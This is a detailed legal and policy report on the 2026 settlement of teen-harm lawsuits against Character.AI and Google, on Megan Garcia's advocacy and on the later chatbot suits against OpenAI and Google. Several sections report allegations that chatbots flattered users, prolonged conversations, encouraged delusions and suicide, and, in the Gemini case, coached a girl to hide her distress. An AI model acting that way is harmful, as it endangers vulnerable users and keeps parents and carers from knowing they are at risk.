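The company's own records could have provided stronger evidence of cause than any published study. Technology companies often test a change by giving it to a random portion of their users and comparing them with the rest. If Character.AI had tested its crisis notices or a less affectionate model this way, it would have had experimental evidence from its own users, many of them teenagers. It is not publicly known whether the company ran such tests, and the parties settled before discovery ended.

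## The settlement of January 2026

The first public sign of a deal came on Tuesday, 6 January 2026, when the parties in Texas asked the federal court in Marshall to pause their case. They had reached a settlement that they expected to resolve the similar cases too, according to Mealey's *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026). The next day, the parties in Florida told Conway that they had agreed to "a mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims between them", as quoted in AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). The parties in Colorado and New York also asked their judges to pause their cases, according to MLex's *Google, Character.AI settle wrongful death lawsuits filed by parents* (2026).

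### The Florida filing

The Florida deal covered everyone still in the case. Garcia and Sewell Setzer Jr., the boy's father, reached it with Character Technologies, Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas and Google.

In a "mediated" settlement, a neutral outsider, often a retired judge, helps the two sides negotiate. The mediator relays offers and may privately tell each side the weaknesses in its case, but can't impose a result. Federal courts in Florida routinely send civil cases to mediation before trial, so the use of mediation doesn't show who first wanted to settle. The talks may have taken place while the litigation continued, since Law360's timeline shows Garcia still opposing Shazeer's attempt to leave the case in early December.

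The parties asked Conway to pause the case so that they could "draft, finalize, and execute formal settlement documents", according to the notice quoted in Wong's *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens*. She instead dismissed the case late that Wednesday, as Tiku reported in *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits* (2026). She gave the parties 90 days, until early April, to finish the paperwork or reopen the case. On 10 April the court gave them more time, according to a later order of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida.

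### The joint statement

Character.AI and the families' lawyers declined to comment when the news broke. About a week later, Character.AI issued a joint statement with the Social Media Victims Law Center, the Seattle firm behind all five suits. As quoted by Legal Newsline, they announced a "comprehensive settlement in principle" of the families' claims "against Character.ai and others". The "others" were evidently Google and the two founders.

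The statement credited Character.AI with "innovative and decisive steps" on teenagers' safety and said that the company and the families "remain committed to working together in the months and years to come". Its warmth is surprising because the families' lawyers had called the app a clear and present danger to American youth. Defendants often negotiate for favorable wording, and Character.AI may have done so here. But Matthew Bergman, the founder of the families' law firm, had already praised the company's ban on open-ended chat for minors.

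According to Duffy, Character.AI also promised to "champion these efforts" and push other companies towards similar standards. The published wording included no specific measure, deadline or outside check, so nobody could hold the company to that promise.

### From a notice to a final settlement

A settlement in principle normally fixes the main terms, above all what the defendants will pay and which claims the plaintiffs will drop. The lawyers then write the full agreement and work out when the money is due, which defendant owes what, whether the families also give up claims they have not yet made, and what anyone may say in public. A health insurer that paid for a child's treatment can often demand repayment out of the damages, which can complicate the agreement.

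When one firm settles for several clients in a single package, the professional rules in most states also require the lawyers to tell each client what the others will receive and to get each client's written consent. Otherwise a firm could accept a poor offer for one family in return for a good one for another.

Once everybody has signed, the defendants pay, usually through the families' lawyers, who deduct their fees and costs. The parties then normally ask the court to dismiss the case "with prejudice", which stops the families from suing again on the same claims.

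Settling a living child's claim usually requires a judge's approval too. A promise not to sue is a contract, and a minor can usually cancel a contract. Without court approval, a girl who settled at 13 might be able to sue again at 18, so the defendants also want the approval.

The child may also need protection from her own parents and lawyers. Her parents often have claims against the same defendants, and if everyone shares one payment, a larger share for them reduces hers. Her lawyers take their fee from it too. The judge therefore considers whether the amount is fair given the strength of her case, whether the fee is reasonable, and who will look after the money until she grows up. Many courts appoint an independent guardian to examine the terms for her. The money often goes into an account her parents cannot touch, or buys an annuity that starts paying when she is an adult.

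AP's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reported that judges still had to approve the agreements. That requirement probably did not apply equally to all six children. Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta had died, and their parents could settle their own claims, though some states require a court to approve certain settlements over a death. J.F. was 17 when his mother sued in December 2024, so he had turned 18 by January 2026 and could normally sign for himself. B.R., T.S. and Nina were still minors.

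On 31 July 2026, almost seven months after the first notices, MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026) reported that the parties in Colorado had signed their agreements but were "awaiting necessary judicial approvals of a minor settlement". A minor settlement is one made on behalf of a child, in this case almost certainly T.S. It is unclear whether a judge has since approved it, or whether judges in Texas and New York have approved settlements for B.R. and Nina.

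The delay could matter to any family still waiting for money from Character.AI. The company entered Chapter 11 on 12 October 2026 and wants to sell its assets free of earlier claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 is the US bankruptcy procedure in which a company keeps operating while a court supervises its debts or its sale.

### The dispute over legal fees

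In Florida, a fee dispute among lawyers lasted into the summer. On 12 February 2026 Newsome Law, an Orlando firm, filed a charging lien, which secures a lawyer's fee against whatever the client recovers. The firm claimed that one of its salaried lawyers had started work on the case in about January 2025 and had signed an agreement that gave the lawyers a percentage of any verdict or settlement. It complained that it had been, in Law360's words, "left in the dark" about the settlement.

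Garcia, the boy's father and another of their law firms asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to strike the lien. The court ordered Newsome Law to produce documents by the next day. The firm's records showed that the lawyer had joined it only on 1 April 2025, from a separate firm with the same majority owner. Newsome Law supplied only an unsigned draft agreement. It argued that the difference between the two firms was "inconsequential" and that the lawyer's work created an implied contract. The court struck the lien on 11 June, calling one of the firm's statements "demonstrably untrue".

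The dispute did not reveal the size of the settlement. But the defendants had very likely agreed to pay something, since there would otherwise have been little reason to fight over a percentage.

### What remains undisclosed

Outsiders don't know the size of the settlement, how the families divided it, or whether Character.AI, Google, the founders or an insurer paid. Google was by far the richest defendant and Character.AI was losing money, so Google may well have paid most of it, but no public document shows that it paid anything.

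There is also no public record of a promise to change the app. The settlement may include safety measures like those Garcia had asked the court to order, but if it does, other parents cannot find out whether the company is following them.

Nolan noted the lack of any admission of liability, which is normal and is weak evidence about who was at fault. Defendants almost always refuse to admit fault when they settle, partly because other plaintiffs would quote the admission. Federal evidence rules also stop a plaintiff from using a settlement to prove that the disputed claim was valid, so a company that admits nothing can settle without helping the next family prove its case.

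The parties have not said whether they agreed to keep the terms confidential, although their silence suggests that they did. A confidentiality clause usually covers the amount, the other terms and the negotiations. It cannot make court papers that are already public secret again, so anyone can still read the complaints, the chat messages reproduced in them and Conway's rulings. Parents can normally still describe what happened to their child unless they have promised not to. Even then, a private contract generally can't stop them from giving court-ordered testimony.

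In a case like this, a court order usually bars the plaintiffs' lawyers from publishing confidential material they receive in discovery, such as the defendants' internal documents, and requires them to return or destroy it when the case ends. The families' lawyers may therefore know a good deal about Character.AI's safety tests that they cannot disclose. At a trial, they could have shown much of it to a jury in open court.

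A judge's approval of a child's settlement could bring some terms to light, but courts often allow the parties to keep the amount sealed.

### Why each side might have settled

None of the parties has publicly explained its reasons for settling, so any account of them is inference. An example with invented figures shows how both sides can gain from a settlement. If a family has a one-in-three chance of winning $9 million at trial, its claim is worth $3 million on average, before its own costs. If the trial would also cost the company $2 million in legal fees, the company can expect to lose $5 million. Any payment between $3 million and $5 million would then leave both better off, on average, than a trial would. A family that can't risk getting nothing might accept less than $3 million, and a company that fears publicity might pay more than $5 million.

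Discovery was probably a strong reason for the defendants to settle. Settling in January spared them about four more months of it and a trial in which a jury would have read a 14-year-old's last messages. Garcia had also asked for punitive damages, which are hard to predict.

Google had more to lose from a bad precedent than from a bad verdict because it sells its own chatbot, Gemini, and rents computing power to other AI companies. If the federal appeals court had ruled that chatbot output is not speech, or that a cloud supplier can be liable as the maker of a component, the decision would have bound every federal trial court in Florida, Georgia and Alabama. By settling, Google gave up the chance to overturn Conway's rulings but made sure that no higher court would endorse them in this case.

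Character.AI's timing also makes sense because its ban on open-ended chat for minors had begun only about six weeks before the notice. A company that is still adding thousands of teenage users may hesitate to pay the first few families, because more families will sue. After the ban, Character.AI could expect fewer new claims, though children who had already used the app could still sue.

Settling all five cases together was also worth more to the defendants than settling Garcia's alone, because even one remaining family could have continued the dispute. The same Seattle firm could have asked for much the same documents in Colorado or New York, and one Texas child's case was already back in court.

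The families might have failed to prove causation, and even a victory would have led to an appeal on First Amendment grounds. If the company had won that appeal, Garcia could have lost most of any jury award. With a trial in late 2026 and an appeal of a year or more, her case would have lasted well into 2028, more than three years after she sued.

The families also risked winning a verdict they could not collect, though this is easier to see in hindsight. A verdict against Character.AI in 2027 would have been a claim against a bankrupt company. The families could also have collected from Google, but only if they proved that Google itself had done something wrong.

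Privacy may also have been reason enough for some parents to settle. The Texas and New York families and T.S.'s parents had sued under initials. A trial could have exposed their children's sexual conversations, school reports and psychiatric records to cross-examination, and perhaps their names to the press. A.F. had already told the Senate that her son had to give a deposition from a mental health institution.

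The lawyers' own incentives deserve some suspicion. A firm that works for a percentage collects nothing if it loses, and it gets paid years earlier if the case settles. But the Seattle firm had built its reputation on suing technology companies, and winning the most famous chatbot case in court would have brought it many more clients. Outsiders cannot tell which incentive was stronger.

### Reactions

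Eric Goldman, the law professor who had criticised Conway's ruling, told Tiku that the settlement could prevent clear rulings on whether AI companies are liable for what their models produce. He said the question had "extraordinary implications for the potential future of generative AI". He regretted the possible loss of those rulings even though he thought Garcia should have lost on several points.

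JURIST's report on the settlement quotes John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, who argues against courts imposing strict liability for AI. He says a court sees the person who was hurt but not the many people the same system helped in less visible ways, so judges could discourage technology that does more good than harm. His objection is weaker against the negligence claims, which would have required the families to prove that the defendants were careless.

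The child-safety group Fairplay published its *Statement on Google and Character.AI Settlement with Families* (2026) on the day of the Florida notice. In it, policy counsel Haley Hinkle said she was pleased to see the families get "some small measure of justice", but that "we must not view this settlement as an ending". She called on Congress to pass a law without waiting for the courts. Steve Padilla, a California state senator who had worked with Garcia on a chatbot law, credited her suit with bringing the dangers to national attention.

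Axios suggested that expensive settlements could deter companies from offering chatbots to children, but expected no major changes across the industry without new laws. Keeping the settlement amount secret weakens the deterrent, because a rival deciding whether to spend millions on age checks cannot compare that cost with what Character.AI and Google paid unless its insurers or lawyers learn the amount.

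Secrecy also harms the public. Parents, doctors and legislators had an interest in what Character.AI's internal records might show about its effect on teenagers. Lawsuits have sometimes supplied such evidence. Minnesota's 1998 settlement with the tobacco industry opened millions of pages of company documents to the public, and researchers have used them ever since.

But Minnesota was a state government, and it settled only after a months-long trial. Garcia and the other parents were private people with no duty to turn their children's cases into a public inquiry. To get the documents released, they might have had to accept less money, or spend two more years hearing the defendants' lawyers argue that something else had caused their child's death. If the public needs the evidence, regulators and state attorneys general are better placed to demand it, because they can investigate without putting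 a grieving family on the witness stand.

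## Megan Garcia's public campaign, 2024 to 2026

Garcia took months to decide whether to make her son's death public. She told People magazine that she still wanted to protect him, but became convinced that speaking out was right because he had done nothing wrong (McCarty, *Google, Character.AI to Settle Wrongful Death Suit*). She began giving interviews when she sued in October 2024, telling CNN that the app's designers had released it "without proper guardrails, safety measures or testing" (quoted in Legal Reader).

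She also set up a charity, the Blessed Mother Family Foundation, to warn families about AI products. *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son's suicide* (Nolan, 2025) reported that in March 2025 she discovered Character.AI was hosting chatbots based on her dead son. Her lawyers told Fortune they were "horrified". The chatbots suggested that the company was checking very little of what its users made, though they were not evidence of how he had died.

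### California's companion chatbot bill

In April 2025 Garcia went to Sacramento to support Senate Bill 243, state senator Steve Padilla's bill to regulate companion chatbots. She treated it as a first step and said that "a comprehensive regulatory framework" would be necessary over time (Los Angeles Times, 2025). She testified to the state Assembly on 8 July, according to *Heartbreaking testimony in California Assembly for AI companion chatbot bill SB 243* (2025). Only four legislators in the two chambers voted against the bill in September, and the governor signed it in October.

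In *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, Garcia said that a companion chatbot would no longer be able to speak to a child about suicide. The law, SB 243, requires companies to adopt a protocol for handling talk of suicide. No law can guarantee the result Garcia described, because a protocol works only if the software recognises such talk.

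### What she told the Senate

On 16 September 2025 Garcia testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. She followed A.F., the mother in the Texas case, who testified as "Jane Doe". Matthew Raine then spoke about his son Adam, who had died by suicide that April, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

In her written statement, Garcia said the companies "knew exactly what they were doing". She based this largely on podcast interviews with Noam Shazeer. In one he said he had wanted to "build this thing and launch as fast as we can", and in another he said the app was meant to replace "your mom", not Google. She wrote that he bragged about this, but in the spoken version of her statement, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), she said he had joked. The interviews are good evidence that he was in a hurry, but weaker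 evidence that he knew the app would hurt children.

Garcia also told the senators that when her son confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never said that it was not human and that he should talk to a person. This may be true of the Daenerys character, which she seems to have meant. But Barron found that a therapist character had urged him to get help.

Garcia also complained that she was not allowed to read some of the evidence in her own case. She had learned through the lawsuit that her son wrote other messages in the minutes before he died. Her lawyers had read them, but she could not, because Character.AI claimed them as trade secrets. Courts often limit who can see confidential documents so that one business can't learn another's methods, but it is hard to see what a competitor could learn from a boy's last messages to a chatbot.

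Nobody at the hearing challenged the parents' accounts. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired it, said he had invited Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and other executives, but none came. Small errors also went uncorrected. For example, after A.F. described a $100 liability cap, Hawley referred to it as an offer of $100, and she confirmed this.

### The duties she wanted in law

Garcia asked Congress to require safety tests, crisis protocols and age assurance (estimating or checking a user's age by more than asking for a birth date). She wanted a ban on "romantic or sensual" replies to children, and a right for parents to obtain their children's data. She also asked Congress to protect state product liability and consumer protection law. Her own suit depended on state law, so a federal statute that overrode it could have left families like hers with no claim. When Senator Amy Klobuchar asked whether anyone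 favoured stopping the states from regulating AI, Garcia said she did not.

When Senator Katie Britt asked each witness for the one change that would matter most, Garcia said that chatbots in their current form were not safe for children and that companies should use proper age verification to keep out everyone under 18. Six weeks later she spoke at the news conference for the GUARD Act, the Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors, according to Fox News' *Mother says AI chatbot encouraged 14-year-old son to commit suicide*.

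Garcia set out her reasoning most fully in written answers to Senator Cory Booker after the hearing. Her lawyers, Meetali Jain and Matthew Bergman, signed the answers, which are therefore partly a legal argument. Garcia (2025) points out that developers already use software to catch requests that break their rules or might infringe copyright. She argues that they could treat talk of self-harm the same way, but don't because they see less legal risk in it.

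The comparison with copyright filters does not hold for indirect messages. These filters can check a chatbot's reply against existing books and songs, but no similar list of phrases would have identified "coming home" as a warning.

She also wanted developers to show, before releasing a chatbot, that it does not facilitate death or violence and poses no irreversible risk to young people's development. Chatbots already on sale would be recalled if they failed. Taken literally, this would keep almost every chatbot off the market, because no test can cover every conversation. Car makers have to pass crash tests without having to prove that nobody will die in their cars. A workable law would have to set a limit on failures, and Garcia did not suggest one.

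If a user was in crisis, Garcia wanted the company to contact rescue services and immediately tell any parent who had linked an account. She acknowledged that ending a conversation abruptly could make someone in crisis feel worse. She also wanted chatbots to store nothing about a user's mental health and to stop returning to self-harm over several sessions. These two requests are difficult to combine, because the software would need some record of earlier sessions to notice the pattern.

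### Why she thought parental supervision was not enough

Garcia had known to protect her son from social media, but wrote that she was "completely unaware about the harms of AI chatbots". Apple had rated the app suitable for 12-year-olds, and parents who use such ratings to decide what a child can download depend on them being accurate.

She gave two examples of controls that children can get round. A parent can use Google's Family Link to block YouTube, but Google's store may then offer a game, apparently safe for four-year-olds, that contains a link to YouTube. OpenAI's parental controls for ChatGPT, introduced after the Raines sued, needed the child's consent, and a child could open another account. Garcia cited a Washington Post journalist who tested the controls by writing messages about self-harm and found that the email alerting the parent took about 24 hours to arrive.

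Her deeper objection was that parental controls come too late, after the company has decided to make a chatbot that remembers what a child confides and makes chatting feel like a private conversation with another person. She wrote that nobody expects drivers to design their own emergency brakes. She conceded that parental controls "may be better than absolutely nothing".

A.F. and the parents of T.S. had all used parental controls, and their experience supports her. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told the senators that only 37% of parents knew their children were using AI. But the comparison with brakes has limits. A brake can be the same for every driver, while even a well-designed chatbot would leave some decisions to parents, who know things about their own child that a company doesn't, such as whether a 16-year-old is fragile or just likes writing stories.

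### Objections to the measures she supported

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed SB 243 because they thought it would burden general-purpose AI models. Padilla answered this kind of objection in a letter to every member of the legislature on 27 August 2025. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla (2025) pointed out that Adam Raine had started using ChatGPT for homework and that it had become his confidant. A law limited to apps sold as companions would not have covered ChatGPT. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that, in other states, technology companies were still trying to get exemptions for some of their main products.

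The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had also supported Character.AI's position on chatbot speech, said SB 243 was not precise enough to satisfy the First Amendment. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association gave senators the usual reply to such objections, that the problem was how the software keeps children engaged and tricks them into believing it is human, not the content. That is a good argument for safety tests and for reminders that a chatbot is not a person, but it does not cover Garcia's proposed ban on romantic replies, which regulates content. Courts have long let states keep sexually explicit material from children, but a ban on anything romantic might stop a chatbot from helping a 15-year-old rehearse a school play.

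Age checks raise a separate problem because a company can't identify children without checking adults too. The GUARD Act would make all chatbots verify their users' ages, according to The Fulcrum's *Senate Committee advances bill banning AI companions for children* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that adults would have to submit identity documents or face scans to use an everyday tool. If about one account in ten belongs to a minor, as Character.AI's figures suggest, a company would check about nine adults for every child.

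Senator Marsha Blackburn compared the internet with liquor stores and strip clubs, which already have to turn children away. But a website might keep a copy of a driving licence, unlike a shop assistant who only glances at it. In her answers to Booker, Garcia called for "reasonable and privacy preserving" methods of checking age but didn't name one.

A ban would also affect teenagers who enjoy companion chatbots or get some comfort from them. Raine questioned whether young people needed AI companionship at all. Garcia argued that the existing products were unsafe, which does not rule out a safer one later.

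### After the settlement

The joint statement of January 2026 said that the families would "continue their education and advocacy efforts", as quoted by Legal Newsline. Garcia continued hers, and on 30 April she was present when the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act by 22 votes to none. More than 400 parents had written to the committee in support, according to Tech Oversight (2026).

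Megan Garcia probably attended the committee's vote on the GUARD Act without testifying, although Fox News' *Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide* reported that she testified that day. *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, describes the parents as watching, and the words that Fox News quotes from her also appear in her statement of the previous September. She also discussed the dangers of chatbots on *Fox News Sunday*.

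The settlement did not stop Garcia from talking about her son or lobbying for new laws, but it may have limited what she could say about Character.AI. The Fox News article names ChatGPT as the chatbot Adam Raine used, but does not name the app in Garcia's case or in that of another mother who had settled. This is weak evidence, since the reporter may have chosen to leave the name out. Garcia may also have made her April appearance before signing a final agreement, because the Florida court had extended the deadline for the paperwork earlier that month.

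The case of Cynthia Montoya, Juliana Peralta's mother, is better evidence of what the settlements allow. The Colorado parties had signed their agreements by the end of July 2026, and in September Montoya appeared in McQue's report for NPR, photographed at home among pictures of her daughter. Her agreement evidently allowed her to appear, though Garcia's could have different terms.

Garcia seems to have made no public comment on Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026. Her settlement agreement may have restricted what she could say, or, if the company still owed her money, she may have been advised to stay quiet. She may also have had nothing to add.

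### Her influence

The clearest evidence of Garcia's influence comes from other parents. A.F., who sued less than two months after Garcia did, told the senators that learning about Garcia "gave me the courage to start my own fight". Nina's mother in New York blocked the app after reading about Setzer's death.

StateScoop described California's SB 243 as "partly inspired" by Setzer's story. In his letter, Padilla called Garcia "a fierce advocate" and said she had joined him twice that year to argue for the bill. Her work on it is well documented, though politicians have good reason to share credit with a bereaved mother. Padilla opened the letter with Adam Raine, whose parents had just sued OpenAI, and used his death to argue for keeping ChatGPT within the bill. Neither SB 243 nor the GUARD Act is named after Setzer. California's next chatbot bill, which the legislature passed in 2026, is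 called Adam's Law, according to *A Victory for Children* from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla.

Her effect on Congress is harder to separate from other influences. Two days after she testified, Senator Josh Hawley demanded documents from Character.AI, Google and three other companies. *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) says his letters noted the parents' testimony. *NPU Applauds Bipartisan Senate Committee Vote Advancing GUARD Act* (National Parents Union, 2026) also credits several families together.

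The senators needed little persuading. Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal had worked for years on a broader online safety bill for children, which had passed the Senate 91 to 3 before stalling in the House. Leaked Meta guidelines had also angered both parties by allowing chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Garcia used the same phrase in her request to Congress.

Character.AI announced its crisis notices on the day Garcia's lawyers announced her suit, so the suit probably influenced at least the timing. The company banned open-ended chat for minors a year later, when it was also under pressure from other families and from Washington, and no outsider can say how much Garcia influenced that decision. She told NBC News that the ban had come "too late" (*Mom who sued Character.AI over son's suicide*).

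## Chatbot liability cases and laws after the settlement

The January 2026 settlement set no precedent because the parties settled before any court decided their cases. Conway's May 2025 order still stands, but it is one trial judge's early view, and other judges may follow or ignore it. The law review article *The Listener's First Amendment* notes that no appeals court has reviewed the order.

An appeal would also have left some questions open, because product liability is state law. A federal judge in Florida can only predict how Florida's highest court would define a product. Most of the later chatbot suits are in California, where judges apply California's rules.

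The settlement did not slow the suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The company faced twelve coordinated cases in February 2026 and about two dozen by July, when lawyers expected the number to reach 50 or more. The growth had begun before the settlement, so it is poor evidence that the payments to Garcia and the other families attracted new plaintiffs. Garcia's complaint and Conway's order probably had more influence. Garcia's lawyers now had claims that had survived a motion to dismiss, and they used much the same claims against OpenAI, a far larger company.

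### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, bringing claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). One of their two firms, the Tech Justice Law Project, also represented Garcia. Like Garcia, the Raines pleaded design defect and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. Their *First Amended Complaint* also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and some employees and investors whom they could not yet identify.

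By mid-November seven more plaintiffs had sued in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Four sued over the death of a relative, and the other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, over their own psychological injuries. Garcia's two law firms and a third firm asked the California courts to assign these seven cases and the Raines' to one judge. In their petition, the firms blame ChatGPT's long memory for intimate details, its human mannerisms, its flattery, its efforts to prolong conversations and its availability at any hour. Most of these complaints would also fit Garcia's case. The complaint about availability is the weakest, since almost every website is available at any hour.

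Under California's coordination procedure, the cases remain separate, but one judge handles the disputes they have in common. This is meant to save work and prevent inconsistent rulings. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026, and late additions brought the total to twelve cases, according to the Superior Court of California, County of San Francisco's *Order Re* (2026). OpenAI supported coordination. The Raines opposed it, perhaps because their case was the oldest and had the most to lose from waiting for the others.

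Murphy paused all twelve cases until a permanent judge took over, and he barred any further challenge to the complaints in the meantime. Conway had ruled on such a challenge in Garcia's case. Murphy's order therefore postponed a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product.

Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that a judge began to plan the next steps at a hearing on 24 July, in litigation that could last for years. Microsoft had also become a defendant by then. No trial date appears to have been announced by early December.

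Tech Justice Law, as the project now calls itself, filed four more suits in San Francisco in October 2026 and expects them to join the coordinated cases. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. His family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT led him, without being asked, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. They say that he had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death (Tech Justice Law (2026)). If so, OpenAI would find it harder to blame earlier troubles. However, a police inquiry can miss troubles that a psychiatric study might find, and a teenager can hide them from both his parents and the police.

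The October suits also accuse OpenAI of deliberately aiding and encouraging suicide, which is a crime in California. This resembles the approach Mary Anne Franks suggested after Conway's ruling, because a court could treat a chatbot's words as speech and still hold that the First Amendment does not protect this kind of speech. The claim would be hard to prove because the plaintiffs would have to show intent through the company's decisions rather than the model's replies.

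One dispute is before both a state and a federal court. First County Bank represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her and then himself, and its suit is among the coordinated state cases. Emily Lyons sued over the same events in federal court in December 2025. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause her case because the state case was so similar. He refused on 13 April 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve every issue (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* correctly reported that he had let the claims proceed, but he had not considered their merits. The two courts could still reach opposite conclusions about the same product and conversations.

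In a Florida case, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). OpenAI's position is stronger here than in a suicide case because courts are generally reluctant to hold a company liable for a crime someone else chose to commit, and a warning to ChatGPT's users would not have reached the people he shot.

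### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI answered the Raines' lawsuit in November 2025, calling Adam's death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

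The hundred referrals help OpenAI less than they seem to, because they show that the software repeatedly detected the danger and the conversations continued anyway. Garcia's lawyers had to explain how a filter could have detected the meaning of "coming home", while the Raines' lawyers can ask a jury the easier question of what a careful company would have done after the tenth or fiftieth referral.

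OpenAI's best argument is the evidence of earlier suicidal thoughts. Under California's substantial-factor test, an existing illness does not clear OpenAI if ChatGPT made it worse, but the Raines have to show that it did. The number of suits against OpenAI does not help them much, because ChatGPT has so many users. The petition for coordination put ChatGPT's weekly U.S. users at 67.7 million. At the national suicide rate of roughly 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year, about 9,500 people in a group that size would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect.

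OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025). Its terms forbade teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbade anyone from using it for self-harm. This is a weak defence against a product claim, because manufacturers normally have to allow for foreseeable misuse, such as toddlers putting painted things in their mouths, and a 16-year-old ignoring a consent clause is at least as foreseeable.

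Finally, OpenAI invoked Section 230. It was apparently the first chatbot defendant to do so, since Bloomberg Government had found none as of October 2025. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, had already rejected the defence when the Raines sued, telling the Daily Journal that "OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT output". The defence is weaker for OpenAI than it would have been for Character.AI, because another user had created the Daenerys character and written its description, whereas ChatGPT's manner comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

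Like Character.AI, OpenAI describes its chatbot as a service, not a product, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

### The states against OpenAI

State governments have also gone to court. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits, which share a legal team and long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as false claims of safety. The states say OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe while the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa has added a separate count about OpenAI's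 tests of autonomous agents, which has little to do with companionship.

These suits avoid the hardest part of Garcia's case. A state that sues over misleading statements usually has to prove only that the company misled consumers, not that the product killed or injured a particular person. The free-speech defence is also weaker, because the statements at issue are OpenAI's own marketing rather than ChatGPT's replies, and courts have long let governments punish false advertising. The penalties normally go to the state, so a family that wants damages for a death still has to sue and prove what caused it.

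Bernard and Hendrix note that nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims at the same time. That makes contradictory rulings likely. It also makes a quiet settlement harder, because nine elected officials would have to agree to it and would want to announce the result.

### The suits over Gemini

Google settled with Garcia as an alleged supplier of Character.AI's chatbot, and it now faces suits over its own chatbot, Gemini. In March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued over the death of his son Jonathan, an adult in Florida. He alleges that over two months of conversations, Gemini drew Jonathan into an imagined war, sent him to scout a possible violent mission and finally coached his suicide. Google replied that Gemini had told Jonathan it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* described the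 case as apparently the first wrongful death suit over Gemini.

A North Carolina couple sued Google in November 2026 over their 13-year-old daughter, called Emma in the complaint. According to her lawyers, Gemini appeared one day in the search page of her school laptop without her looking for a chatbot, and within a few months she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it (EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google*, 2026). The lawyers allege that Gemini diagnosed her with severe disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress, and that nobody at her school or home received an alert. Emma survived. The case is now in federal court in California (Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*).

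Google cannot use its main arguments from Garcia's case here. It designed and trained Gemini and put it in its own search engine, so Emma's parents do not need to argue that Google supplied a component part or aided and abetted another company. They also have an unusually good response to the argument that they should have supervised her more closely, because the school issued the laptop.

### How the main arguments have fared

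More than two years after Garcia sued, very few judges had ruled on the questions her case raised. The table includes the social media litigation in Los Angeles, where the plaintiffs make similar arguments about design.

| Case | Is it a product? | Section 230 | Free speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies (federal court, Florida, 2025) | Yes, for claims about design | Not raised | Judge not prepared to call the output speech |
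| Walters v. OpenAI (state court, Georgia, 2025) | Not at issue | Not part of the outcome | Judge applied constitutional limits on defamation |
| ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (state court, California) | No known ruling | OpenAI has raised it; no known ruling | No known ruling |
| Lyons v. OpenAI (federal court, California) | No known ruling | No known ruling | No known ruling |
| Social media cases (state court, Los Angeles) | No | Excludes some features, but not the whole case | Defence failed after trial |

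Conway is the only judge in the table who accepted the product theory, and she did so for only part of one case. Lawyers sometimes overstate how settled the theory is. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* treats her ruling as having made the language model itself a product, and suggests that this could weaken later Section 230 defences. Classifying the model as a product would not necessarily weaken those defences, because a product can also carry other people's words, and a judge would still have to ask who wrote the words that did the harm.

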